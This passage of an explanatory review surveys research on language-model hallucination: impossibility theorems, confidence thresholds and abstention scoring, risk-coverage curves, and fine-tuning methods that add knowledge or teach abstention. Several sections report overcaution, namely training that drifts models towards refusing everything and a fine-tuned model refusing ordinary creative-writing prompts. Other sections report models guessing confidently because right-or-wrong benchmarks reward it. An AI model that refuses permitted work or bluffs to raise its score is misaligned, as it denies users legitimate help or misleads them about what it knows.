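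They conclude that any practical problem with hallucination comes from the data or the algorithm, not from the limit that the diagonal argument proves. That is correct, but it doesn't show that anyone could collect enough data to make the rate negligible, since a realistic data set still leaves out many people's birthdays.

Whether Rote Memorizer hallucinates also depends on how abstention is counted. Suzuki and colleagues count the empty string it outputs as a hallucination unless an empty string is an acceptable output, but most users would regard it as a refusal to answer. If it counts as a refusal, Rote Memorizer never hallucinates, however little data it has, provided that its stored answers are true, and more data only lets it answer more questions.

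### Gödel and the halting problem

*LLMs Will Always Hallucinate, and We Need to Live With This* (Banerjee, Agarwal and Singla, 2024) reaches a similar conclusion from two classic results in logic. Kurt Gödel proved that if a program can list a consistent set of axioms rich enough for arithmetic, some statements can be neither proved nor disproved from those axioms. Alan Turing proved that no program can determine, for every program, whether it will eventually stop or run for ever. If such a predictor existed, someone could write a program that runs the predictor on itself and then does the opposite of what was predicted, as in the example with the boxes.

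According to a summary in Karpowicz (2025), *On the Fundamental Impossibility of Hallucination Control in Large Language Models*, the Gödel argument is that a model cannot verify all its responses because its training data is always incomplete. The halting argument is that a model that could always recognise its own hallucinations could also solve the halting problem. Banerjee and colleagues conclude that every stage of a model's operation, from compiling the training data to generating text, has a non-zero probability of producing hallucinations, and that neither better data nor fact-checking can remove them.

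A model can still avoid giving a false answer to an undecidable question. It could run a program for an hour, report that the program stops if it does so in that time, and otherwise say that it doesn't know. Suzuki and colleagues give the example of the continuum hypothesis, a statement about the sizes of infinite sets. It can be neither proved nor disproved from the usual axioms of mathematics, and a model can correctly say so.

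Banerjee and colleagues also define hallucination broadly enough to include incomplete answers, such as one that names only one cause of the First World War. Counting omissions makes hallucination much harder to eliminate, even though an incomplete answer can consist entirely of true statements. Showing that the probability of hallucination is non-zero also leaves open whether it is one in ten or one in a trillion.

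### Karpowicz's four properties

Karpowicz's own theorem concerns how a model combines what it knows. It treats the model as an auction in which internal components, each with some knowledge, bid to influence the response. These components include attention heads, which determine how much each earlier word influences the next. Karpowicz proves that four properties cannot all hold when the components disagree about something relevant to the question.

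| Property | What the definition requires |
|---|---|
| Truthfulness | Each component does best by reporting its own knowledge accurately |
| Conservation of information | The components' "information contributions" add up to zero |
| Revelation of relevant knowledge | A component with relevant knowledge never loses by reporting it |
| Optimality | The response is as close to the labelled truth as the accessible knowledge allows |

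None of these means that the model states nothing false. Truthfulness, for instance, applies to the components, not to the response. The contradiction comes from conservation. The first of Karpowicz's three proofs uses the Green–Laffont theorem from economics, under which payments must follow a particular formula in auctions where honest bidding is always the best strategy. Karpowicz treats information contributions as these payments and shows that in some cases they add up to more than zero, which conservation forbids.

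The second proof drops the assumption that the components' knowledge is independent. Each component gives a probability for every possible answer, and the model takes a weighted average. If two components with equal weight give the correct answer probabilities of 0.9 and 0.1, the average is 0.5. Under the logarithmic scoring rule, which takes the natural logarithm of the probability given to the correct answer, this average scores −0.69, while the two components' scores average −1.20. The gap of 0.51 means that the contributions do not add up to zero, and Karpowicz interprets such gaps as overconfidence. But the model's probability of 0.5 is less confident than the first component's 0.9. A gap appears whenever the components give the correct answer different probabilities, even if the model answers correctly. The third proof derives a similar gap from the arithmetic of the transformer, the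 architecture behind most language models.

Conservation is an even stranger requirement in another of Karpowicz's theorems, where a contribution is an amount of relevant information. Such amounts cannot be negative, so they add up to zero, as conservation requires, only if no component adds anything relevant. A model that correctly recalled the capital of France would therefore violate conservation.

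Karpowicz's opening example also undermines the idea that hallucination is unavoidable. Someone asks a model about the outcome of talks between two countries. The model has the information that the talks took place and that one country wanted a trade agreement, but not how they ended, and it could say so. Karpowicz accepts that this reply is truthful and uses the available knowledge. His only objection is that users may find it irritating and unsatisfying. The theorem describes a real tension between the four definitions, but a model can violate one of them without hallucinating.

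### Validity and breadth

The fixed table avoids falsehoods by leaving out most of what is true. In 2024, Jon Kleinberg and Sendhil Mullainathan began a line of theory that examines whether a generator has to leave out so much to avoid falsehoods. They adapted a game that E. Mark Gold and Dana Angluin had used to study how a learner can work out a language from examples. *(Im)possibility of Automated Hallucination Detection in Large Language Models* (Karbasi, Sous and colleagues, 2025) describes the game and its variants.

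An adversary secretly picks a *language* from a known list. A language is a set of strings that represents all the true statements in one possible world. The adversary reveals the language's members to a learner one at a time and gives no examples of false statements. In *identification*, the learner must eventually settle on the right language. In *generation*, it only has to reach a point after which everything it produces is a new member of the language.

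For example, let the statements be the whole numbers, and suppose that either all of them are true or all but one. A learner that has seen a million numbers, but not 17, cannot tell whether 17 is false or just has not come up yet, so it cannot reliably identify the language. It can still generate true statements by always choosing a number larger than any it has seen or produced. It eventually passes the false number, if there is one, and everything it produces after that is true.

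Angluin showed in 1980 that identification is possible for only a very limited range of lists. Kleinberg and Mullainathan proved that generation is possible for every list of infinite languages, even if the list is infinitely long. So in principle, a generator can avoid false statements from some point onwards, even if it trains only on true ones.

The drawback in the example is that the learner never goes back to the small numbers, nearly all of which are true. Kalavasis, Mehrotra and Velegkas (2024), in *On the Limits of Language Generation*, study the trade-off between hallucination and this loss of range, which researchers call *mode collapse*. A generator has *breadth* if it can produce every true statement. To have breadth in the example, the learner would have to include 17 if it is true and exclude it if it is false, but it cannot tell which. Kalai and colleagues summarise this work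 as showing that, for broad classes of languages, any model that generalises beyond its training data either produces invalid statements or fails to produce all the valid ones.

A chatbot can be useful without full breadth, since it does not need to be able to produce every true statement. Other researchers have studied weaker requirements, and Karbasi and colleagues mention one, representative generation, that is achievable for every countable collection of languages. The trade-off resembles the one between errors and coverage, but a model could attempt every question it receives and still lack breadth.

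### Detecting hallucinations automatically

Karbasi and colleagues use the same game to study whether a separate program could detect a model's false statements. The detector receives true statements one at a time and can check whether the model would produce any given statement. It must eventually settle on the correct answer to whether the model ever produces a false one. They prove that this is possible only for lists of languages that a learner could identify, and few lists meet that condition.

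For example, suppose a model produces every whole number, and the adversary reveals all of them except 17. If the detector never objects, the adversary withholds 17 forever, and the detector has missed a false statement. If the detector does object, the adversary reveals 17 and withholds another number. By repeating this, the adversary eventually reveals every number, so the model made no false statements, yet the detector keeps objecting.

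The general proof turns a detector into a learner. The learner treats each language on the list as if it were the output of a model and runs the detector on it. It discards any language that lacks a revealed statement, and any that the detector flags for containing a false one. The first language left on the list is eventually the right one. (Karbasi and colleagues illustrate the difficulty with the multiples of 1, of 2, of 3 and so on, but a learner can identify those languages, because the smallest number revealed eventually gives the answer. The theorem itself is unaffected.)

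Labelled errors make detection possible for every countable list of languages. Suppose that the detector receives every possible statement, true or false, with a correct label. It classifies the model as free of hallucination until it receives a statement labelled false that the model would produce, and from then on it classifies the model as hallucinating. If the model produces any false statement, the detector receives that statement after a finite time.

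Both results hold only in the limit. The detector needs a finite number of examples, but that number can be arbitrarily large, and there is no way to tell when its verdict has become final. The verdict also concerns the model as a whole, so one false statement among billions is enough for the detector to judge that the model hallucinates. Karbasi and colleagues leave open how many labelled errors a detector needs and what happens when some labels are wrong. They see their theorem as support for training with human feedback and cite experiments in which labelled examples improved detectors. In one, Amos Azaria and Tom Mitchell trained a classifier on a model's internal states, using sentences marked as correct or incorrect, and it significantly outperformed methods based on the model's output probabilities. The theorem offers a reason for such gains, since true examples alone do not show which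 other statements are false.

### Which sense of elimination each theorem rules out

None of these theorems sets a minimum rate of hallucination in ordinary use, even under the restricted conditions in which the singleton-rate bound does.

| Theorem | Sense of elimination it rules out | Does it limit the rate in ordinary use? |
|---|---|---|
| Diagonal theorem (Xu and colleagues) | On every possible input, if the model must answer every question and the truth can be any computable function | No |
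| Gödel and halting arguments (Banerjee and colleagues) | On every possible input, if the model must answer undecidable questions | No; they give a probability above zero but no figure |
| Four incompatible properties (Karpowicz) | None | No |
| Negligible probability (Suzuki and colleagues) | None; it is a positive result | No; the rate can approach zero with enough correct data |
| Validity and breadth (Kalavasis and colleagues) | On every possible input, for many collections of languages, if the model must also be able to produce every true statement | No |
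| Detection (Karbasi and colleagues) | None; it rules out a reliable detector trained only on true examples, for most collections of languages | No |

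## When a model should answer and when it should abstain

Most of these theorems don't apply to a model that can abstain, but the fixed table avoids them by declining almost every question. A useful model has to answer some questions and abstain on others, depending on how likely its answer is to be right and how much harm a wrong answer would do.

### The answering rule

Suppose a test gives 1 point for a right answer and 0 for abstaining, and takes away p points for a wrong answer. If a model's answer has a probability q of being right, the expected score for giving it is q − p(1 − q). Answering beats abstaining when this is above zero, which happens when q is greater than:

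t = p/(1 + p)

This t is the *confidence threshold*. Rearranging the same formula gives p = t/(1 − t), the penalty that makes a chosen threshold the best one.

| Penalty for a wrong answer | Answer if the chance of being right is above |
|---|---|
| 0 | 0% |
| 1 | 50% |
| 3 | 75% |
| 9 | 90% |

With a penalty of 3, an answer that is 80% likely to be right earns 0.2 points on average, and one that is 70% likely to be right loses 0.2. (The 2025 paper by Kalai and colleagues pairs the 75% threshold with a penalty of 2, which is a slip. The Nature version has 3.)

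A test can create the same incentive without negative marks by giving one point for a right answer, t points for abstaining and none for a wrong answer. If t is 0.75, guessing raises the expected score only when the guess is more than 75% likely to be right.

The rule is much older than language models. C. K. Chow set it out in *On optimum recognition error and reject tradeoff* (1970) for pattern-recognition systems that can reject an input instead of classifying it. According to *Optimal strategies for reject option classifiers*, Chow assigned one loss to misclassification and another to rejection, and looked for the strategy with the lowest expected loss. He also worked out how errors and rejections trade off. In the scoring used here, the penalty for a wrong answer is the number of right answers worth giving up to avoid it. If a model's probabilities are accurate, answers given with 75%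 confidence are correct three times in four, so raising the threshold slightly above 75% removes three right answers for each wrong one. With a penalty of 3, the gain and loss cancel exactly.

### Why right-or-wrong grading rewards guessing

A test that counts only right answers has a penalty of 0 for wrong ones, so its threshold is also 0. Kalai and colleagues prove that abstaining is never the best choice on such a test, even when the model's confidence is very low. At least one possible answer has some chance of being right, so giving it earns more than zero on average, while abstaining earns zero. A model with no information about the birthdays of 1,000 people will get about three right by guessing, and it will outscore a model that abstains on all 1,000.

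Kalai and colleagues checked ten benchmarks that feature on influential leaderboards. Nine grade answers as right or wrong and give no credit for abstaining. The tenth, WildBench, has a language model grade replies on a ten-point scale, and its instructions may discourage abstaining even more. A fair reply with factual errors or hallucinations gets 5 or 6, while a reply that does not meaningfully help the user gets 3 or 4. "I don't know" may fall into the lower group.

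Developers use accuracy scores to choose between data sets, architectures and algorithms, so Kalai and colleagues expect them to favor models that guess. To illustrate the problem, the researchers tested a simple remedy on four models from Google, OpenAI, xAI and Anthropic. Each model answered all 4,326 SimpleQA questions twice, compared its two answers, and abstained if they were inconsistent. Both errors and accuracy fell in all four models, so a developer who looked only at accuracy would have rejected the remedy.

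This is good evidence that the incentive exists, but it does not measure how much hallucination the incentive causes. Developers can also ignore the incentive. For example, OpenAI released gpt-5-thinking-mini even though it was slightly less accurate on SimpleQA than the older o4-mini.

### Stating the threshold in the question

Penalties for wrong answers are not new. India's entrance exams for engineering and medicine and earlier versions of the American SAT have used them, as have researchers who study hallucination. Kalai and colleagues propose that each question state the penalty or the confidence threshold, for example by telling the model to answer only if it is more than 90% confident because a mistake costs 9 points. They also propose that developers of mainstream tests, such as the programming benchmark SWE-bench, adopt this practice, because a few specialised hallucination tests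 cannot outweigh the many tests that reward guessing.

When a test doesn't state the penalty for a wrong answer, a model can't match its caution to that penalty, so no single model can be best at every penalty unless it is always right. Stating the penalty makes that adjustment possible, so one model could be best at all of them. If a question has no penalty, the test writer can say so and ask for a best guess, so a model that normally abstains a lot doesn't have to lose accuracy.

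Kalai and colleagues call the behaviour they want *behavioural calibration*. At every stated threshold, the model answers when its chance of being right is above the threshold and abstains when it is below. The model does not have to report its confidence as a number. A tester can check its behaviour by asking the same questions at several thresholds and comparing the numbers of right and wrong answers.

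In *Are LLM Decisions Faithful to Verbal Confidence?*, Wang, Zhou and colleagues (2026) found very little of this behaviour in ten models from 2025. The models abstained about equally often at every stated penalty from 0.1 to 100, a range that corresponds to thresholds from 9% to 99%. Telling them to use their confidence when deciding made almost no difference.

Wang and colleagues then decided for the models when to abstain, by applying the threshold to the confidence each model had stated. On Humanity's Last Exam, a set of very hard questions, every model scored better at penalties of 10 or more. GPT-5-mini's score, scaled to allow for the size of the penalty, rose from −0.54 to −0.09. They conclude that the models have useful information about their own uncertainty but don't act on it. The scores on this test are weak evidence that the models have such information, because all ten still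 scored below zero, the score a model would get by always abstaining. Some of the improvement may have come from answering fewer questions.

*Causal Evidence that Language Models use Confidence to Drive Behavior* (2026) takes a more favourable view. Researchers measured four models' confidence on 1,000 multiple-choice questions, then gave the models the option to abstain and used the confidence measurements to model when they did. Both papers can be right, because a model may abstain on the questions it is least sure about and still fail to adjust its threshold when the penalty changes. Developers can also use the penalty as a reward signal in reinforcement learning, but Che, Yuan and colleagues show in *Abstention as an Action Can Kill Both the Reward Gradient* (2026) that a model trained this way can drift towards refusing everything.

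### Two OpenAI models on SimpleQA

On SimpleQA, gpt-5-thinking-mini got 22% right and 26% wrong, and o4-mini got 24% right and 75% wrong. If each wrong answer loses p points, a model's score per 100 questions is the number of right answers minus p times the number of wrong ones.

| Penalty | Threshold | gpt-5-thinking-mini | o4-mini |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0% | 22 | 24 |
| 0.04 | 4% | 21 | 21 |
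| 1 | 50% | −4 | −51 |
| 3 | 75% | −56 | −201 |
| 9 | 90% | −212 | −651 |

The scores are equal when 22 − 26p = 24 − 75p, so the break-even penalty is 2/49, or about 0.04. It is this low because o4-mini's 51 extra attempts added only two right answers. Someone would prefer o4-mini only if they were content with extra answers that are right about 4% of the time.

With a penalty of 1 point for each wrong answer, which the AA-Omniscience benchmark also uses, both models score lower than a model that always abstains. But the penalties were applied afterward, and the models weren't told of any when they answered, so these scores measure their default behavior. Either model might have scored better if the questions had stated the penalty.

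The percentages alone also don't show whether the newer model is better at answering or only more cautious. If o4-mini had withheld answers at random until it attempted only 48 questions, it would have had about 12 right and 36 wrong, much worse than the newer model's 22 and 26. If it had withheld the answers it was least sure of, it might have come much closer. Kalai and colleagues also found that when the questions include the scoring rules, GPT-5-mini (the Nature version's name for the newer model) becomes more accurate than o4-mini. GPT-5-mini had apparently been abstaining on some questions that it could have answered correctly.

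### The risk-coverage curve

It is fairer to compare two models when they answer the same number of questions. The tester has each model answer every question and records a confidence score for each answer, then ranks each model's answers from most to least confident and counts the errors among the top 10%, the top 20% and so on. The *risk-coverage curve* plots *risk*, the share of attempted answers that are wrong, against coverage. *Capability Self-Assessment in Large Language Models* (2026) traces the approach from Chow to a 2010 paper by Ran El-Yaniv and Yair Wiener.

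Risk is the share of attempted questions that a model gets wrong, while the error rate is measured over all questions. On SimpleQA, gpt-5-thinking-mini attempted only 48% of the questions, so its error rate of 26% corresponds to a risk of 54%.

Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Strong yet Controllable LLM Abstention without Learning to Abstain*, show that neither error rate nor accuracy alone measures how well a model decides when to abstain. One model answers 5% of questions and gets 99% of those right, so its error rate across all questions is 0.05% and its accuracy is about 5%. Another answers 80% and gets 90% of those right, so its error rate is 8% and its accuracy is 72%. The first model's lower error rate doesn't show that it is better at deciding when to abstain, because the second might also be 99% right on the 5% of questions it is most sure about.

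A change in training can lower the error rate by moving the model along its curve, so that it makes fewer errors because it answers fewer questions, or by improving the curve, so that it makes fewer errors at the same coverage. The table gives invented figures for a model before and after a change that improves its curve.

| Questions answered, out of 100 | Wrong answers, original model | Wrong answers, improved model |
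|---|---|---|
| 40 | 4 (10%) | 2 (5%) |
| 70 | 14 (20%) | 7 (10%) |
| 100 | 35 (35%) | 25 (25%) |

Suppose the original model answers 70 questions, and its developer wants to halve the risk from 20% to 10%. The developer could have the model answer only 40 questions (the 40-question row), which would give users 36 right answers, or switch to the improved model and still answer 70, which would give them 63.

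Moving along the curve can still be worthwhile. Going from 70 answers to 40 removes ten wrong answers and 20 right ones, which raises the score if the penalty is above 2 and lowers it if below. Whether this counts as progress therefore depends on how much mistakes harm the user. A curve that is lower at every level of coverage is better for everyone. But real curves can cross, and then one model suits cautious users and the other suits users who want more answers.

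Zhang and colleagues split an improvement at fixed coverage into two parts, better answers and better choices about which answers to withhold. When the original model above answers 70 questions, 21 of the 30 answers it withholds would have been wrong, which leaves 35 − 21 = 14 errors. Suppose the improved model also withholds 30 answers, including 23 that the original would have got wrong, and has learned the right answer to five of the questions it does attempt. It then makes 35 − 23 − 5 = 7 errors, seven fewer than the original. Two of those seven avoided errors come from better choices and five from better answers.

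The split matters when judging methods said to teach abstention. Zhang and colleagues compared one such method, TruthRL, with a much simpler one that left the starting model unchanged and withheld its least confident answers. Across three models and three sets of factual questions, 84% of the answers withheld with TruthRL would have been wrong, compared with 85% for the simpler method when it used the best of three confidence measures. TruthRL's remaining advantage came from answering better.

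Better selection of answers can also improve a curve without giving the model new knowledge. In *Can Language Models Learn When to Abstain?*, Terven, Córdova-Esparza and colleagues (2026) left Qwen3-14B unchanged and trained a separate selector to decide which of its answers to show. Compared with a filter based on the model's own confidence, the selector raised coverage on the quiz questions of TriviaQA from 20.2% to 30.9% and lowered risk from 23.0% to 14.5%. For every 100 questions, that means about 26 right answers instead of 16, with the number of wrong ones almost unchanged at between four and five. On NQ-Open, another set of factual questions, the selector beat the filter but still scored worse than always abstaining, so an improved curve on one set of questions doesn't guarantee good decisions on another.

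### When confidence carries no information

Suppose a model gets 60 out of 100 questions right and is equally confident about all of them. If it withholds half its answers at random, it will have about 30 right and 20 wrong. Its error rate falls from 40% to 20%, but its risk is still 40%, so its curve is flat. A developer who reported only the error rate could present this as a large reduction in hallucination. The model does best by answering everything if the penalty is below 1.5 and nothing if the penalty is higher.

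Confidence that is merely too high is easier to deal with. With a penalty of 3 for wrong answers, a model loses 0.6 points on average for each answer it rates at 90% if only 60% of those answers are right. A developer can correct the scale or raise the threshold, as long as the model's more confident answers are still right more often. When the size of the error varies, one threshold may not be enough. *Multiple Reject Thresholds* shows that Chow's rule no longer gives the best trade-off if the probabilities contain errors, and proposes a separate threshold for each class of data. A chatbot might similarly need a stricter threshold for dates of birth than for capital cities.

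A better confidence measure can help a lot on one test and hardly at all on another. *When Should a Language Model Trust Itself?* (2026) examines models that check their own answers. Using this check as the confidence score cut risk at 50% coverage from 46% to 32% for the small model Qwen-1.5B on ARC-Challenge, a set of science questions. The gains were much weaker on TruthfulQA, which tests for common misconceptions. A self-check can do harm if it gives wrong answers higher confidence than right ones, because the model then tends to withhold right answers and give wrong ones.

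### Partial knowledge and hedged answers

The rule so far allows only a full answer or none, but a model may know that someone was born in autumn without knowing the date. Suppose it is 90% sure of the season, 40% of the month and 2% of the day. With a threshold of 75%, the best reply is "in autumn", the most specific claim above the threshold. Kalai and colleagues build this into behavioural calibration, under which a model should give the most useful response in which it is sufficiently confident. They admit that sorting replies into right, wrong and abstained, as their own scoring does, is a "false trichotomy".

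*When Should LLMs Be Less Specific?* (2026) applies a similar idea, called selective abstraction, to longer texts. The method makes individual claims less specific until confidence in them is high enough. It uses a sample of prompts to set the confidence threshold so that the risk on new prompts will probably stay close to a chosen target, and in tests it did.

A hedged answer such as "perhaps 10 September, but I'm only 40% sure" leaves the decision to the user. Someone who needs only 25% confidence can use the date, while someone who needs 75% can ignore it. If the 40% is accurate, this reply is more informative than "I don't know", although a test that grades only the date would still penalize a wrong one in full. Kalai and colleagues note, however, that it would be unnatural for a model to say it is 1/365 certain of a birthday, and in that case "I don't know" is just as informative.

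### Users with different thresholds

A model can guess freely when a wrong answer does no harm, as in a pub quiz, but it should be almost certain before telling someone how much weight a lift can carry. Under the invented figures above, the original model does best with no penalty for wrong answers by answering all 100 questions, for 65 points. Of the three levels of coverage in the table, 70 answers are best at a penalty of 1 (42 points) and 40 are best at a penalty of 3 (24 points). At a penalty of 9, even 40 answers score zero, so the model should answer fewer still. The improved model can score 75, 56, 42 and 20 points at penalties of 0, 1, 3 and 9.

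If the original model always answered 70 questions, it would suit only one of these users. To serve the others, it has to adjust when it answers to fit a stated threshold, or the developer has to let each application set its own confidence cut-off.

Users may also dislike abstention, which can be represented as a penalty for abstaining. If a wrong answer loses p points and abstaining loses a points, the threshold for answering falls to (p − a)/(1 + p). With a penalty of 3 for a wrong answer and 1 for abstaining, the threshold is 50% instead of 75%. If the two penalties are equal, the threshold is zero, and the user wants the model to guess whenever it is unsure, which is also what right-or-wrong tests reward.

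## Changing the training data and the fine-tuning examples

Training examples can give a model more knowledge or teach it to abstain, but badly chosen ones can make it hallucinate more.

### Larger models and repeated facts

Model size, repetition and the variety of wording in the pretraining text all affect how many facts a model retains. In *Physics of Language Models*, Allen-Zhu and Li (2023) trained small models on biographies of invented people. When each biography appeared in only one wording, the models memorised the text but mostly failed to answer questions about it, even after fine-tuning on questions about other people. Training on several wordings of each biography largely solved the problem.

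Giving a model more knowledge doesn't teach it what to do when it doesn't know an answer. Suppose a model knows the answers to 40 out of 100 questions and guesses wrongly on the other 60. If a larger version knows 60 and guesses wrongly on the other 40, the error rate falls from 60% to 40%, but both versions give a wrong answer whenever they don't know the right one.

The AA-Omniscience benchmark separately reports a hallucination rate, which is the number of wrong answers divided by the number of questions the model did not get right. Jackson, Keating and colleagues (2025), in *AA-Omniscience*, put 6,000 difficult questions to 36 models and told them that admitting ignorance was better than answering wrongly. Among models with published sizes, larger ones were clearly more accurate, but they did not consistently have lower hallucination rates. Meta's Llama 3.1 405B had a better net score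 (right answers minus wrong ones) than larger versions of the Chinese model Kimi K2. *AA-Omniscience* attributes this to Llama's hallucination rate of 51%, one of the lowest at the time.

GPT-5, at its high reasoning setting, got 39% of the questions right and answered 81% of the rest wrongly. Claude 4.5 Haiku got only 16% right but answered 26% of the rest wrongly. Out of 100 questions, that is about 49 wrong answers from GPT-5 and 22 from Haiku. Accuracy has since risen a lot, but the most accurate model is still not the one with the lowest hallucination rate. In Artificial Analysis' *AA-Omniscience v1.1*, launched in October 2026, Claude Fable 5.1 has the highest accuracy, at 68%, and Gemini 4 Argon has the lowest hallucination rate, at 4%.

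### Fine-tuning on facts the model does not know

Using supervised fine-tuning to add missing facts can make a model worse at recalling the facts it already has. Gekhman, Yona and colleagues (2024) measured this in *Does Fine-Tuning LLMs on New Knowledge Encourage Hallucinations?* with PaLM 2-S, a mid-sized Google base model. They first asked it each question 170 times, varying the example questions in the prompt and adding some randomness. If it never gave the right answer, they classed the fact as unknown.

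They then fine-tuned the model on sets of equal size with different shares of unknown facts, and tested it on other questions. When half the facts were unknown, accuracy was 43.0% if training stopped early and 38.8% after 50 passes through the data. The model learned unknown facts much more slowly than known ones, so stopping early avoided most of the harm. Removing the unknown facts also worked. In the most extreme case, when all the training facts were unknown, accuracy on the facts the base model had known best was 95.6% with early stopping but 55.8% after 50 passes.

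Training a model on answers it didn't know to questions like "Where is this place?" could also make it worse at kinds of question that were not in the training set, such as "Who founded this company?" After 50 passes through the training data, a model trained on facts that the base model sometimes got right scored 43.2%, while one trained on the facts it knew best scored 40.0%, so the results don't support keeping only the best-known facts.

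In *Unfamiliar Finetuning Examples Control How Language Models Hallucinate*, Kang, Wallace and colleagues (2024) propose that a model has no good way to predict the particular answer to an unfamiliar training question, but can still reduce its training penalty by learning what answers to such questions tend to look like. On this account, it later gives the same sort of answer to any unfamiliar question.

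In one experiment, researchers fine-tuned Llama 2 7B on multiple-choice questions, chosen so that the right answer to every question unfamiliar to the model was B or C. On familiar test questions, the model favoured the right answer. As the questions became less familiar, its predictions approached an even split between B and C, whatever the right answer was. This would explain why a model fine-tuned only on confident answers also answers confidently when it knows nothing.

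### Why new facts damage old ones

Kang and colleagues' explanation covers questions that a model could never answer, but it accounts less well for the loss of facts that the model used to know. In *Why Fine-Tuning Encourages Hallucinations and How to Fix It* (2026), Kaplan, Gekhman and colleagues reproduced that loss in newer models. They fine-tuned Qwen 2.5, an open-weight Chinese model, on 8,000 facts it knew and 8,000 it did not. Its accuracy on other facts it had known peaked at 93%, then fell by about 15 percentage points as it learned the new ones. There was no such fall when the training set contained no new facts.

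Kaplan and colleagues found that the harm from training a model on unknown facts depends on the names in those facts. They invented places and assigned each to a real country. Some places had names made from pieces of real ones, such as Bergadena, from Bergamo and Pasadena, and others had random codes, such as Loc_fcfb46ee. The model learned both sets completely. Learning a million realistic names cut its accuracy on facts it had known by 39 points, while learning a million codes cut it by at most 4 points. If training had simply taught the model to answer without knowledge, the two sets should have done roughly equal harm.

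They conclude that new facts interfere with stored facts about similar names. A model represents the invented name Bergadena much as it represents Milan, so learning that Bergadena is in Greece also pushes its answer for Milan towards Greece. In tests with 10,000 new facts, the loss grew steadily from 2.1 to 10.3 points as the invented names more closely resembled real ones.

*Self-distillation* prevents most of the drop. The developer briefly trains the model on known facts and keeps a frozen copy. The developer then trains the model on the new facts, with a penalty when its output probabilities move away from the copy's. This reduced the drop from about 15 points to about 2, and the model learned almost as many new facts as before. The developer has to run the copy alongside the model during training.

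Updating only the model's attention layers also protected the old facts, but the model learned just 1% of the new ones. Both methods also worked on 15,000 ordinary instruction examples. Standard fine-tuning on those examples lowered accuracy on known facts by 7.4 points from its peak, compared with 1.7 points for self-distillation. These results support the 2024 finding but show that the damage is avoidable.

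Interference may not be the only reason that training on new facts causes hallucination. *Understanding New-Knowledge-Induced Factual Hallucinations in LLMs* (2025) reports that such training makes a model give less weight to the name in a question and more to the surrounding words. Adding a small amount of known material late in training restored the weight on the name and substantially reduced hallucination.

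### Labelling unknown questions "I don't know"

If models copy the answers attached to unfamiliar training questions, a developer can attach "I don't know" to those questions. The developer first has to find out which questions the model can answer. A simple procedure is to ask the model each question ten times, count the right answers and choose the training target based on the count. The counts below are invented.

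| Question | Right out of 10 | Target if 5 are enough | Target if 8 are needed |
|---|---|---|---|
| What is the capital of Australia? | 10 | Canberra | Canberra |
| Who designed the Sydney Opera House? | 6 | Jørn Utzon | I don't know |
| When was a certain village councillor born? | 0 | I don't know | I don't know |

The cut-off acts as a confidence threshold. Requiring eight right answers out of ten suits users for whom a wrong answer does about four times as much harm as a right one does good. But ten samples give only a rough estimate of how often the model is right. A model that answers a question correctly half the time will get eight or more right in about 5% of cases, and will then train on an answer it doesn't reliably know. The labels also reflect what one model knows, so a developer has to repeat the procedure for a model with different knowledge.

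Zhang, Diao and colleagues (2023) popularised this approach in *R-Tuning*, using a simpler test in which the model answers each training question once. They then train the model to give the correct answer, followed by "I am sure" if its own answer was right or "I am unsure" if it was wrong. Their main method therefore still trains the model on answers it doesn't know, which Gekhman and colleagues later found to be risky. Another version replaces the answer with an expression of uncertainty.

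They also tried asking each question ten times and measuring how much the answers varied, without checking whether the answers were right. This was usually better than the original method at ranking right answers above wrong ones. However, it misses consistent errors, because a model that gives the same wrong answer ten times appears certain.

Meta used a related procedure for Llama 3, described in *The Llama 3 Herd of Models* (2024). The developers took passages from the pretraining data and had the model write a factual question about each one. The model answered each question several times, and Llama 3 judged the answers against the passage. If the answers were consistently informative but wrong, Llama 3 wrote a refusal to use as the training target. The description gives no figure for the procedure's effect. R-Tuning has remained in use, and *Do Retrieval Augmented Language Models Know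 When They Don't Know?* (2025) used it in experiments on models with retrieval because developers had widely adopted it.

Gekhman and colleagues do give figures for relabelling. They took the training set in which half the facts were unknown and replaced the unknown answers with "I don't know". Their percentages imply these rounded results for every 100 test questions:

| Target for unknown facts | Right | Wrong | Abstained |
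|---|---|---|---|
| Correct answer | 43 | 57 | 0 |
| "I don't know" | 36 | 22 | 41 |

Relabelling removed about 35 wrong answers and seven right ones, so it raises the score whenever the penalty for a wrong answer is above about 0.2. The original model would have lost about 18 right answers if it had abstained on 41 questions at random, so the relabelled model had evidently learned something about which questions to avoid. It also held up better under long training. After 50 passes, it was still right on 61.8% of the questions it attempted, the same as with early stopping.

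The labels have to match what the model knows. When Kang and colleagues fine-tuned another model with the same number of "I don't know" examples but assigned them at random, it abstained about as often on familiar questions as on unfamiliar ones.

### Removing unknown claims from longer answers

A biography may contain dozens of claims, and replacing the whole biography with "I don't know" would discard the ones the model knows. In *Stick to What You Know*, Becker, Kemmler and colleagues (2026) removed only the unknown claims from 3,468 example answers. For each claim, a stronger model wrote five questions, and the base model, Qwen 3 4B, answered each one twice. They kept the claim if at least two questions produced a supporting answer and no more than two produced a contradicting one. The stronger model then rewrote the example without the unknown claims, or wrote a refusal if too little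 was left.

Becker and colleagues tested the fine-tuned models by asking for biographies of 500 people. Wikipedia supported 36.0% of the claims after ordinary fine-tuning and 56.2% after the new method, Recall Rewrite. But refusals rose from 4 to 252, and supported claims fell from 5,061 to 2,561. Unsupported claims, calculated from these figures, fell from about 9,000 to about 2,000. They describe the result as a more conservative policy, not better writing at the same coverage.

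They also ran a controlled version of the experiment in which every training set had the same number of refusals but a different share of known claims. When all the factual claims in the training set were known, 51.8% of the claims in the biographies were supported, compared with 39.5% when half were known and 39.1% when none were. This confirms that Gekhman and colleagues' finding holds for long answers, and it suggests that removing only some of the unknown claims may help very little.

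The procedure takes a lot of computation because it needs ten answers from the base model for every factual claim, plus work by the stronger model. The fine-tuned model also refused prompts it should have answered. On a test of following instructions, it refused 30 of 541 prompts, mostly requests for creative writing.

### Ranking answers by factuality

Preference training uses pairs of answers to the same prompt, one marked as better. *Direct preference optimisation* trains the model to make the better answer more probable relative to the worse one, without a separate reward model. In *Fine-tuning Language Models for Factuality*, Tian, Mitchell and colleagues (2023) marked the more accurate answer as better, regardless of which one people might prefer.

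Researchers had a model write ten short biographies of each of 296 well-known people. One program split each biography into separate claims, and another checked the claims against Wikipedia. In each pair of biographies of the same person, the one with the higher share of supported claims counted as better. Ten biographies make 45 pairs, so a small set of names yields thousands of comparisons without human labelling.

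The table shows the average number of claims per biography for 59 other people, using versions of Llama 2 7B.

| Training | Correct claims | Incorrect claims |
|---|---|---|
| Supervised fine-tuning | 12.2 | 5.2 |
| Meta's own chat version | 19.0 | 6.4 |
| Factuality rankings | 17.1 | 2.0 |

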